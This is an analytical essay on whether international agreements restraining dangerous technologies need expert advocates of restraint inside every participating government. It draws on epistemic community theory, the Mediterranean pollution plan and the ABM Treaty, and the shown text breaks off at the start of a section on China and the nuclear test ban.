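# Do international technology agreements need expert safety constituencies on every side?

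## What the question means and how it can be tested

International technology agreements are promises between governments to limit, ban or supervise a technology. Governments have made such promises about refrigerant gases, germ weapons and nuclear material, and are now discussing them for artificial intelligence. Political scientists have long paid attention to the role of scientists and other specialists, who can tell officials what causes a danger and what would reduce it. But political scientists disagree about whether every participating government needs its own experts.

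Suppose a technology worries the scientists of only one of two rival great powers. In the first country, researchers who know the technology well testify before the legislature, sit on advisory committees and press for limits. In the second, the researchers build the technology and nobody with any standing argues against it. Can the two governments make an agreement that holds? One answer is no, because the second government has nobody it trusts to say that the danger is real, so it will refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Another is that the first country's experts can persuade both governments. A third is that governments sign when limits suit them, for security or financial reasons, and that expert advocates make little difference on either side.

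People who give these answers often talk past each other, because they mean different things by an expert, by an agreement and by "need".

### Who counts as an expert

Most of the literature starts from the "epistemic community". The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term for a "network of professionals" whom others recognise as expert in some field, and whose claim to know things that bear on policy carries authority. The members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

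1. values, or "principled beliefs", that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, drawn from their study of the problem, about what produces it and which policies would change the outcome;
3. standards of evidence, set within the group, for judging what counts as knowledge in their field;
4. a policy aim, meaning a set of problems to which they direct their professional skill, presumably because they think human welfare will gain.

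Other groups have some of these but not all four. Haas gives the example of the dispute over the international management of whaling. The whaling industry's managers were defending an economic interest, and the environmentalists were lobbying for a cause. Only the cetologists, the scientists who study whales, made up an epistemic community. Haas distinguishes these groups by how they respond when the evidence goes against them. Experts whose causal beliefs have failed should withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an industry lobby or a pressure group stays in it.

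A government's own technical staff are a harder case. Haas argues that bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of a profession can also share methods without sharing a view of what ought to happen, as when a ministry's chemists agree on every measurement but not on policy. Government employees can still belong to an epistemic community, though, and Haas expects members to seek official posts because that is how their ideas take hold. People's arguments and the grounds for them are a better guide to membership than their employer. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, the United States Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

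Critics think this account is too generous to experts. The political scientist Mai'a Cross defends the concept in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), but also collects the main objections to it. James Sebenius argued that experts end up bargaining like everyone else in politics. Ronald Krebs asked whether they might just reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. That would be a problem for agreements between rivals, because specialists who see the world as their defence ministry does would tell the ministry little that it did not already believe.

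The term "epistemic community" is also used loosely. Claire Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, chapters and books that cite Haas's essay, and concluded that writers seldom identify a community by its four shared beliefs. More often they apply the term to any group of experts who give policy advice. So when a history of a treaty mentions an epistemic community, the reader still has to find out who the experts were, what they wanted and which government they were talking to.

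An expert safety constituency is a group of specialists inside one country who press their own government to restrain a technology because of its dangers. It is a national form of what Haas called an epistemic community. Haas allowed for national communities that direct their efforts largely at a single country, and gave as examples the American and Soviet groups that Emanuel Adler had described in nuclear arms control. "Expert safety constituency" is a narrower term because it also specifies the policy aim, whereas an epistemic community may want fewer limits. For example, Cross reviews the case of a network of specialists who persuaded governments to open up trade in services, which those governments had thought risky.

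Experts in different countries also do not necessarily agree. In studies of growth hormones for cattle and of a hormone that raises milk yields, Dunlop found that European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and that governments used their advice to justify different policies. Counting the specialists on each side is therefore of little use unless we also know what they were asking for.

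### Signature, depth and compliance

The claim that a state needs experts "for an agreement" can mean that without them the state will not sign (signature), will not accept an agreement that requires it to change much (depth), or will not do what it promised (compliance). Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

Depth is the least obvious of these. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, treat it as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement, and had drawn hopeful conclusions from this.

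Their reply includes a story about a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals help. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that has not. She counts about the same low number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises that they expect somebody to break, so a good record of compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep.

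Downs and colleagues also quantify how the depth of an agreement affects the temptation to cheat. In their model, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to cut it. Either can gain for a while by cheating, so each has to threaten to suspend the deal if the other does. With the values they chose, threatening a two-round suspension is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and require longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. If domestic experts help keep a government from cheating, the effect should therefore be clearest in deep agreements, because governments have little to gain by cheating on shallow ones.

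Any estimate of a treaty's depth is rough because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state of affairs at signature or a projection of the trend before it as a substitute. Either is enough to distinguish extreme cases. A country that has already closed its only factory for some weapon can sign a ban on it and comply perfectly without changing anything. A country that signs the same ban with ten factories running, and secretly keeps two open, has accepted a deep agreement and broken it. If neither country had expert advocates, both cases would count against the claim that signature requires them. The first case would provide no evidence about depth, while the second would fit fairly well with the claim that compliance requires expert advocates.

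### What "need" means

In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, the methodologist Jan Dul (2026) defines a necessary condition as one without which the outcome does not occur, and whose absence nothing else can make up for. This is stricter than ordinary speech, where "necessary" often means little more than "important". His example is a university that admits only students with a high school diploma. An applicant without a diploma cannot get in, but the university may also reject applicants who have one. In the same way, expert advocates could be necessary for an agreement without being enough to bring one about, so talks that fail despite their efforts do not show that they were unnecessary.

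If expert advocates are strictly necessary for signature, no government without them will freely sign a treaty to restrain a dangerous technology, so a single clear counterexample disproves the claim. A weaker claim is that they are probabilistically necessary, meaning that governments seldom sign without them. One counterexample does not disprove this. Testing it requires knowing how common such cases are, which a handful of treaties can only suggest. Most people who say that both sides need their own experts probably mean the weaker claim, which is also more useful to a diplomat who wants to know how likely an agreement is.

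Researchers can test either claim by looking for cases that have the outcome but lack the condition. In *Theory*, a chapter from an online predecessor of his book, Dul recommends first imagining such cases, then asking whether they show that the claim is wrong or just badly worded. An apple pie requires apples, but they don't have to be green or red. The same may be true of experts. A government with no advocates of restraint at home might still rely on foreign ones, through a visiting scientist or an international panel. That would disprove the claim that every side needs its own experts, but not the claim that someone has to supply them.

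The opposite mistake is to word the condition so broadly that it can hardly fail. Any state capable of building a dangerous technology employs people who understand it, so "specialists were present on every side" will be true of almost any agreement between great powers. The condition is informative only if it specifies what the specialists argued for and whether anyone in government listened.

### The constituency scale

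Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength and objects to treating them as either present or absent. Her survey of the literature also lists access to top decision makers among the things that make experts persuasive. A scale from 0 to 3 accounts for both strength and access. For example, suppose that biologists have invented a vaccine that spreads on its own between wild animals, and that some of the biologists fear it could mutate into something harmful.

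| Rating | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specialists | A small country has nobody who works on the vaccine. Its agriculture minister learns of it from a foreign newspaper. |
| 1 | Specialists who do not argue for restraint | A national institute employs forty virologists on the vaccine. They are eager to release it. |
| 2 | Specialists who argue for restraint without access to decisions | Virologists at several universities call for a moratorium. The ministry ignores their letters, and none of them sits on an official committee. |
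| 3 | Specialists who argue for restraint with access to decisions | A virologist who wants a moratorium chairs the committee that advises the cabinet, and two colleagues travel with the delegation to the treaty talks. |

Organised expert opposition gets a separate note, because it can exist alongside a strong constituency and a single number would hide it. The country rated 3 might also have a society of vaccine researchers who tell the same cabinet that the fear is baseless. Dunlop cites a real example from Jeremy Youde's work on health policy in South Africa, where an epistemic community and what Youde called a "counter-epistemic community" gave opposing accounts of AIDS and proposed opposing remedies.

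The line between 2 and 3 is the hardest to draw. An observer who infers that the experts had access because the government signed has made the theory true by definition, so the evidence for access has to come from something other than the signature. Haas suggests checking which names recur on delegation lists, who drafts the background reports for intergovernmental meetings, and who briefs the diplomats. For what the experts believed, he recommends their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews.

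A signatory rated 0 or 1 is evidence against the claim that every side needs expert advocates. A signatory rated 2 is evidence only against the stronger claim that their government must also listen to them. Ratings apply to individual countries rather than whole agreements, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each have their own rating for the ozone talks. This follows Haas, who wanted to compare countries where an expert community had been active with countries where it had not.

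Each rating describes the situation when the agreement was signed. That suits questions about signature and depth, but compliance stretches over decades, and experts can gain or lose access in that time. Any large change after signature therefore needs to be recorded too.

### The four main cases

The agreements below all restrain something dangerous, and the United States and the Soviet Union took part in every one. They differ a good deal in what the parties promised and in how far anyone could check compliance.

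| Case | Date | Danger | Main parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone protection (Montreal Protocol) | 1987 | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases that thin the ozone layer | United States, European Community states, Soviet Union, Japan | To halve use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s; later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Disease used as a weapon | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and many others | To stop developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons and to destroy existing stocks, with no system of inspection |
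| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Military rivalry, territorial conflict and nuclear testing on the continent | Twelve states, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Argentina and Chile | To use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, ban nuclear explosions there, make no new territorial claims and open stations to inspection |
| Early nuclear safeguards (statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency) | 1956 | Diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, India | To create an agency that helps civilian nuclear projects and may inspect those it helps |

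## The view that every side needs its own experts

On this view, a government restrains a dangerous technology only when experts inside its own system persuade it to. A rival's scientists cannot take their place, however good their evidence, because the rival might gain if the government believed them.

The reasoning comes from Haas and the political scientist Emanuel Adler. They wrote the special issue's closing essay, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), which a Spanish journal published as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (2009). The essay explains how experts could bring rival governments to agree, but neither Haas nor Adler claims that every government must have its own experts.

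### From uncertainty to agreement

The account starts with leaders who do not know where their interests lie. Haas, borrowing a definition from the political scientist Alexander George, calls leaders uncertain when they lack either adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge needed to judge where different actions would lead. A leader who wonders whether a rival is about to attack wants intelligence about the rival's intentions, but one who wonders what a gas does to the upper atmosphere needs specialists to interpret the physical evidence.

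Leaders often do not realize how little they understand, so they may not seek advice until there is a crisis. Adler and Haas give the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. It made Americans fear a surprise missile attack, and officials turned to experts on strategic weapons. Governments that regulated whaling likewise turned to experts after catches fell steeply. Uncertainty also makes ordinary political calculation harder, because leaders who cannot tell who would gain or lose from a policy cannot easily identify their allies.

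The experts then describe the problem in a way that changes what the government wants. In the self-spreading vaccine example, one country's agriculture minister sees a cheap way to protect the nation's herds. An adviser explains that a mutated strain could cross the border in either direction, so the country is exposed to its neighbours' mistakes as well as its own. This gives the minister, who still wants to protect the herds, a reason to want a treaty.

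Adler and Haas argue, for example, that experts persuaded governments to open up their service markets partly by calling the exchange of services "trade". Governments had been used to thinking of many services as public or natural monopolies. The new label put the subject under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war treaty for lowering trade barriers. If governments had taken it to the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development instead, they might have ended up with more regulation of services.

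Next, the experts need a place in government. Haas expects them to gain influence through regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, as busy leaders delegate work to them. They do not have to be numerous, since most of the communities in the 1992 studies had fewer than thirty-five members. Once in office, they can also help a government keep its commitments. Adler and Haas credit economists in the US executive branch with helping to keep the country to the trade agreement's rules when public opinion favoured protectionism.

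Meanwhile, colleagues abroad are doing the same in their own capitals. They read the same journals and meet at conferences, so they press several governments at once, even if nobody has planned it. When the delegations meet, they already share an idea of what causes the problem and can argue about amounts and dates.

The case for needing experts on every side depends mainly on this last step. If only one delegation changes its mind, the other still has the same goals. Haas acknowledged that studies of shared knowledge had not explained how anyone persuades a reluctant state to accept a causal account that conflicts with its idea of its own interests. Domestic experts are one answer, because their government has less reason to suspect them of working for the other side.

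The process can fail at several points, even when every country has experts. Leaders who already know an issue well tend to pick advisers who agree with them. Experts can split into opposing groups, as the whale scientists did when better methods of estimating a sustainable catch made existing tensions worse. Scientists in different countries may also want different policies. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that the scientists' policy preferences varied with their political values and national context. Experts may also agree that cooperation would not leave the parties better off. Haas mentions talks on international commodity agreements, which collapsed after new research suggested this.

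### What Haas and Adler claimed

Haas did not hold the strict form of the view. He called epistemic communities "one possible provider" of the advice that uncertain leaders want, and wrote that a community need not be transnational. He also allowed that experts might persuade one government, which then influences others. He added that how far experts get their way still depends heavily on the international distribution of power. Dunlop's summary of the approach also leaves room for a treaty without such experts, since policymaking would merely follow more conventional and less reflective paths.

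Adler and Haas argue that experts who have power in only one country have only as much international influence as that country has over others. Experts who can influence several governments at once contribute more directly to aligning policies. Having experts on every side is therefore a substantial advantage, but a powerful country can make up for their absence elsewhere. In the essay's equally cautious English abstract, cooperation "may thus depend" on how far states use their power on behalf of practices that experts "may have helped create".

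The 1992 essays come closest to the strict view, that every side needs its own experts, when they discuss compliance. They suggest that experts in a small state have little effect on other countries' actions, but can discourage their own government from evading an agreement and press local companies to obey it. A large state's experts cannot do this from abroad, at least not from inside the small state's ministry. The essays therefore support the claim that experts in several capitals make agreement more likely, and that experts at home make a government more likely to keep its promises.

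A stronger claim needs a separate argument, and the best one is probably about distrust. A government may accept a friendly country's research on whales and still dismiss a military rival's warning about a weapon, so if home-grown experts are indispensable anywhere, it should be between rivals. Most of the 1992 studies concerned subjects such as whales, banking, food aid and trade, in which the parties were not preparing to fight one another. The exception is Adler's own study of missile defence, in which American ideas spread to Soviet experts.

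### The Mediterranean

The best evidence for the view comes from the effort to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s the countries around the sea, several of them on hostile terms, began a joint programme called the Mediterranean Action Plan. Its legal core was the Barcelona Convention of 1976. The first protocols covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills. A later one covered pollution from land, a deeper commitment because it applied to the factories and sewers that coastal cities depend on.

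In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas argued that the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then turned their governments towards new objectives and, by acting together across borders, helped bring national policies closer. In his book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), he compared the countries and found that governments in which ecologists and marine scientists had gained a foothold supported the plan more strongly and did more to carry it out. Algeria's leaders at first saw pollution control as a rich country's concern that would hold back industry, but they supported it more firmly after such specialists gained influence at home. Egyptian policy moved the same way.

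This is the kind of pattern that the view predicts, but other causes could have produced at least some of it.

Wealth is the obvious alternative explanation. A rich government can afford both marine laboratories and sewage works, so the two would tend to appear together even if nobody listened to the scientists. Algeria and Egypt count against this explanation because both were much poorer than France or Italy. But they do not rule it out, because Algeria's oil income rose steeply in the 1970s, and a government with more money may find pollution control easier to accept.

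Differences in exposure to pollution threaten Haas's argument less, because a coastline's exposure changes slowly and cannot easily explain why a government changed its mind within a few years. But governments respond to the pollution they know about, and marine scientists measure it. A country that opens a laboratory learns how dirty its water is and at the same time gains people with a professional interest in cleaning it. Haas could fairly reply that this is how experts are supposed to work. That reply leaves open whether the measurements would have had the same effect if a foreign research ship had taken them.

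French policy is harder to rule out. France had the largest economy on the Mediterranean and long-standing ties with North Africa, and could have used aid or pressure to get its neighbours to cooperate. On Adler and Haas's own account, the experts' influence abroad would then have been French influence. French leadership alone would not explain why governments' responses varied with their scientists' standing, but it might if France put most of its effort into countries where scientists were already gaining standing. Comparing Algeria with Tunisia and Morocco, which also had close ties to France, would be a natural check.

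Adler and Haas offer a fourth explanation. They note that the ecologists drew up an agenda broad enough for other groups to benefit from supporting it. Haas also describes several groups of natural scientists as allies who shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns but not all their values. A laboratory director who backs the plan because it brings research work may never argue for restraint. Such a director belongs at 1 on the constituency scale, however many colleagues the ministry employs. Counting marine scientists therefore overstates the number of advocates, and some of the support that looks like the result of persuasion may have been closer to the effect of a side payment.

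The order of events matters even more, because governments set up the plan first and, on Haas's account, the plan then gave the experts power. So the case can support the claim that experts at home lead governments to do more of what they have promised, but it cannot show that governments needed influential experts at home before they would sign. Frantzi and Lovett make a similar distinction in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?* They treat the idea that the theory used to explain how the plan emerged also explains how it operates as a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

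Even so, Haas's study is better evidence than most theories of international cooperation have. He compared governments that faced the same agreement over the same years, and some of them changed course. In *Still Saving the Mediterranean*, written thirty years after Haas's book, Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer judged the book and its central concept still highly relevant. But the study covers one region and one kind of problem, and pollution control does not require a government to give up something that might decide a war.

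### Does it matter how united the experts are?

If the presence of experts explains only part of the pattern, the rest may depend on what kind of group they form. Cross thinks scholars have paid too little attention to this. She hypothesizes that more internally cohesive communities are more likely to have a strong influence on policy. She treats professionalism as a community's central attribute, and argues that scholars should understand both knowledge and uncertainty more broadly. In Haas's account, a crisis does much to make governments listen to experts, whereas Cross puts more weight on the experts themselves and on their mutually beneficial relationships with governments.

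Under her revision, "experts on every side" can't be measured just by counting the advocates in each capital. If two countries each have fifty specialists who want restraint but disagree about what to restrain, those specialists might achieve less than twenty people, spread unevenly between the two countries, who trained together and trust one another's results.

The evidence that cohesion matters is mixed. The whale scientists fit the hypothesis, since governments moved away from their advice after the scientists split. Arms control fits less well. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, suggested that the American community was really several factions with common ground against shared rivals, yet he gave it a key role in the agreement to limit missile defences. Perhaps experts need to agree only on the measure under discussion. Cross presents her idea as a hypothesis and calls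 for comparative research to test it, because most earlier studies looked at a single case. Researchers will have to measure cohesion before they know the outcome, since a group that succeeded is likely to look united in hindsight.

In an interview on Faculti's *Epistemic Communities of Practice* (2023), Adler called the original research programme pioneering but incomplete, saying it had neglected how knowledge and power relate to practice.

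### The charge of circularity

Researchers usually know how a negotiation ended before they study it. They can read the treaty, look for specialists who wanted something like it, and conclude that those specialists were influential, while overlooking specialists who wanted something else. This is as circular as inferring from a country's signature that its experts had access to policymakers.

Adler and Haas reply that in every one of the 1992 studies, the author established what the experts believed before they became involved in policy, and did so without inferring it from what they did. Haas adds that a researcher should trace the experts' activities, show that they influenced decision makers at particular moments, and identify other credible outcomes that they helped to rule out. The researcher should also examine policy before, during and after the experts were active. The Mediterranean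 study does well by this standard because the experts' power varied between countries.

The reply is less convincing about the choice of cases. A scholar who studies a negotiation because experts were prominent in it will learn little about how often governments ignore prominent experts. Haas himself reports that studies of scientists' effect on American policy and regulation had found slight and passing influence at best. Cross describes a study of acid rain policy by Anthony Zito, a sceptic. Zito chose the European Union as an easy test because experts there have many ways to reach decision makers. Even there, he found that experts were more likely to have influence early in the policy process.

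The 1992 volume includes one partial failure, John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who helped plan the world economy after the Second World War. They had a good deal of influence over the monetary system but much less over trade, which was more political. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, said the economists won fairly easily in Congress because monetary questions were so dull. This suggests that experts may struggle to decide policy on a technology that generals and voters care about.

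### What would refute the view

Several kinds of evidence could count against the view:

1. A government whose own specialists are absent, or do not argue for restraint, freely accepts a deep agreement with a rival. This would count against the claims about signature and depth.
2. A government decides to negotiate first and promotes advocates of restraint afterwards. An observer at the signing ceremony would see experts on every side, but they would be a result of the decision. Dated cabinet papers and appointment records could show this.
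3. Foreign scientists or an international panel change a government's mind while its own specialists are silent or opposed.
4. Specialists in two countries give their governments conflicting accounts of the danger, and both governments accept the same demanding limits anyway. Matching advice would then be unnecessary, even if each side had plenty of experts.
5. Governments without expert advocates keep their promises as well as governments that have them, when cheating would be equally tempting and equally hard to detect. This would undermine the claim about compliance, which is the part that the Mediterranean evidence supports best.

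## The view that one country's experts can be enough

A government can also learn about a danger from another country's experts. On this view, specialists in one country work out why a technology should be limited, and their government adopts the idea. The idea then spreads through meetings and negotiations to a rival country where nobody had been arguing for limits.

The main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against each other's nuclear missiles. While most studies at the time concentrated on international epistemic communities, Adler traced the treaty to an American one, "a national group of experts" whose thinking the US government chose as its basis for negotiating with the Soviets. He compared the process to evolution: experts produce many ideas, governments select a few, and those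 last and spread.

### How arms control became American policy

In the 1950s, much American thinking about nuclear war came from physicists who had worked on wartime weapons and radar, and from economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Some had begun by trying to improve the country's defences. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the staff of a 1957 government study of the problem. Adler cites his recollection that the study convinced him it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war.

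The economist Thomas Schelling argued that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding war. They might agree to limit the weapons that made war more likely, even if they kept all their other weapons and still distrusted each other. This approach, called arms control, required much less of governments than disarmament did. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to it in 1960, and a book version published the next year sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

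These experts had access to decision-makers. President Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House after Sputnik, with Wiesner among its members. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, hired analysts from RAND. *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), a White House memorandum on a missile defence discussion, lists Wiesner and three other past or present presidential science advisers as attending with President Lyndon Johnson and the military chiefs.

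Other experts disagreed. Many officers found the new theory odd, because it seemed to imply that the United States should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own cities. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called an article by Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York "outrageous". But the opponents of missile defence outnumbered its supporters. Herman Kahn, a strategist who thought the public debate one-sided, estimated that opponents made up about ninety percent of the scientists who spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence.

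### Why missile defence looked dangerous

Most people would expect a shield to make war less likely. The opposite argument is easier to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and neither would start a war if it expected 200 or more to land on its own territory. A surprise attack by A would destroy 70 percent of B's warheads. B could still launch the remaining 300, so A does not attack. A then builds 250 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead.

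| Situation | Warheads B launches | Warheads A stops | Warheads that land on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks first, without interceptors | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| A attacks first, with interceptors | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| B attacks first, A has interceptors | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The interceptors do little to protect A from a full attack by B, but they stop most of the missiles B has left to retaliate with after A strikes first. In a crisis, A would therefore be much safer attacking than waiting. B can work this out and may decide to launch before it loses its missiles. If B builds interceptors too, both countries have a reason to strike first.

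B can also build more warheads. If a share *s* of its *N* warheads survives an attack and A has *I* interceptors, then *sN − I* warheads get through. With *s* at 0.3 and *I* at 250, B needs (200 + 250) / 0.3, or 1,500 warheads, to land 200. That is 500 more than it had. A may respond with more interceptors, and B must then add more than three warheads for each new one. B can keep this up only if warheads are much cheaper than interceptors, and McNamara believed that offensive weapons were cheaper.

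The interceptors do not even have to work, as long as B fears they might. Rani calls all this the strategic stability argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study published on the Effective Altruism Forum. The argument makes sense only to a government that wants to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, so the argument would have been unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists.

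### From Pugwash to Glassboro

Soviet scientists encountered it through the Pugwash Conferences, a track-two dialogue that began in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and it tried to control who went and what they said. Even so, the conferences gave scientists from the two countries almost their only chance to talk with each other about nuclear weapons.

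Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation appears to have been deeply sceptical of the American case, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Rani regards this change as the best evidence that the Americans changed anyone's mind, although the evidence rests largely on the memories of two of the American scientists who talked to the Soviet delegate. In 1965 a smaller Soviet-American study group began to meet, and it continued for ten years. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty led the American side.

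Soviet leaders took longer to accept the case against missile defence. British ministers put it to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, early in 1967. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kosygin called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. According to another document from the Archive, dated March 1967, he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other to build more offensive weapons, but he thought nuclear war would no longer be a threat if every country perfected its defences.

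In June 1967, McNamara explained the argument in person to Soviet Premier Kosygin, who was meeting Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Read's official summary, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, reports that Kosygin was "still shocked" that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

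Part of the disagreement at Glassboro was about the agenda, though historians of the treaty often treat the summit as the moment when the two countries' ideas were furthest apart. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit lunch, Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems. Johnson replied that they meant offensive ones as well, and Kosygin then said he saw little prospect of progress while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

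Kosygin accepted the Americans' causal claim but rejected their conclusion, so he was not the uncertain leader Haas's theory describes, who needs a specialist to explain the problem. He could be persuaded later only if he changed his mind about what defences were for, or if some other consideration outweighed that view.

Other Soviet officials may have been easier to convince. In another National Security Archive document, a Soviet contact told an American that his government had had a long debate, in which opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that a diplomat was unable to answer. The contact thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak to Kosygin in front of so many people, because he himself had found McNamara much more convincing in private.

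### What changed Soviet policy

In 1968 the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on missile defences and offensive weapons together. An American commentary from that year, reposted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara for this. Soviet negotiators later proposed extensive limits on missile defences. The treaty allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile launchers, and in 1974 the parties cut this to one each.

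In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives Soviet scientists much of the credit for the change. They had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and to members of the government's arms control commission. The leaders also followed what happened at Pugwash. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the leaders heard about the dispute. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* names two of the scientists who helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

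Nobody has found a good record of scientists giving this advice to the leaders who took the decision. Rani reports only very limited evidence of direct appeals. According to notes of a conversation with Evangelista, posted as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the organisation's influence is hard to trace because its conferences were private and its structure was complex. Much of the testimony comes from scientists who took part and would naturally like to think that they mattered.

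The leaders had other reasons to sign. Soviet engineers had been struggling to build a missile defence that worked, and Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success. If their advisers had already told them that missile defence was hopeless, they would lose little by giving it up and would get better relations with Washington in return. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's account, in which the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and needed the scientists' argument to persuade them to give it up.

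Expense is a weaker explanation than failure. A government that finds a weapon too costly can build less of it. According to an American assessment reposted as *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), the Soviet Union might respond to a shortage of money by spreading construction over more years or limiting its extent. A treaty becomes attractive when a government can trade a programme it no longer wants much for limits on a rival's.

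The American programme gave Moscow a reason to bargain. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light missile defence against China, in the same speech in which he warned of the arms race's "mad momentum". In 1969 President Richard Nixon turned it into Safeguard, whose main purpose was to protect American missile silos. Adler acknowledges that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were well ahead in technology, and lists other motives for signing, including recognition as an equal power and money for the civilian economy.

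It is unclear how seriously Moscow took Safeguard. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate to save the programme. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a reposted set of American notes from the month of the signing, said that Safeguard would have been limited in any case, and that a race in missile defences might not win political support. The notes were meant to help officials sell the agreement, and those officials had reason to play down what the United States was giving up. But Soviet leaders could also follow the Senate's arguments. If Safeguard persuaded them to negotiate, the American scientists who campaigned against it were weakening their own government's best bargaining chip.

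The ABM Treaty also changed fairly little of what each government would otherwise have done. The Soviet Union kept the system it was building around Moscow, and neither country had immediate plans for a defence that could stop a full attack by the other. The treaty is therefore good evidence that one country's experts can supply the idea for an agreement, but weaker evidence that they can persuade a rival to give up something it badly wants.

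### Were the Soviet scientists an independent constituency?

American ideas could have reached the Soviet leaders in two ways. American officials could have explained them directly, as McNamara tried to do, in which case the Soviet Union needed no advocates of its own. Or American scientists could have convinced Soviet scientists, who then tried to persuade their own government. If the second happened, the Soviet Union had an expert safety constituency by the time it signed. The treaty would then show only that contact with foreigners can create such a constituency, and it would not be a counterexample to the claim that every side needs one.

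In 1983 a group within the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control organisation. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, an article in Physics Today, reports that the group credited American physicists with helping to persuade leading Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences could easily be defeated and would only speed up the arms race.

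But some conditions in the Soviet Union already favoured the American argument. Evangelista found Soviet critics of missile defence who had never attended Pugwash and had formed their views by reading American arguments and thinking about the technology themselves. The Soviet armed forces were also moving towards a strategy of deterrence during the 1960s, for reasons that probably had little to do with scientists' meetings. And although physicists such as Artsimovich got their opinion from abroad, they could check for themselves whether cheap decoys would defeat an interceptor, so their government had good reason to trust their judgement.

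On the constituency scale, the Soviet Union was probably at 1 in January 1964. It had plenty of specialists, but there is little sign that anyone in the Pugwash delegation was pressing for limits on missile defence. By 1972 it was probably at 3. The scientists' positions and connections are evidence that they had access, even without counting the treaty's signing as evidence, though a reader who wanted proof that they used that access might say 2. The United States was at 3 in 1972, with organised expert opposition to missile defence.

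### China and the nuclear test ban

China is a second test case, because it had few arms control specialists when it began to take part in international arms control. In 1963 the Chinese government denounced the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

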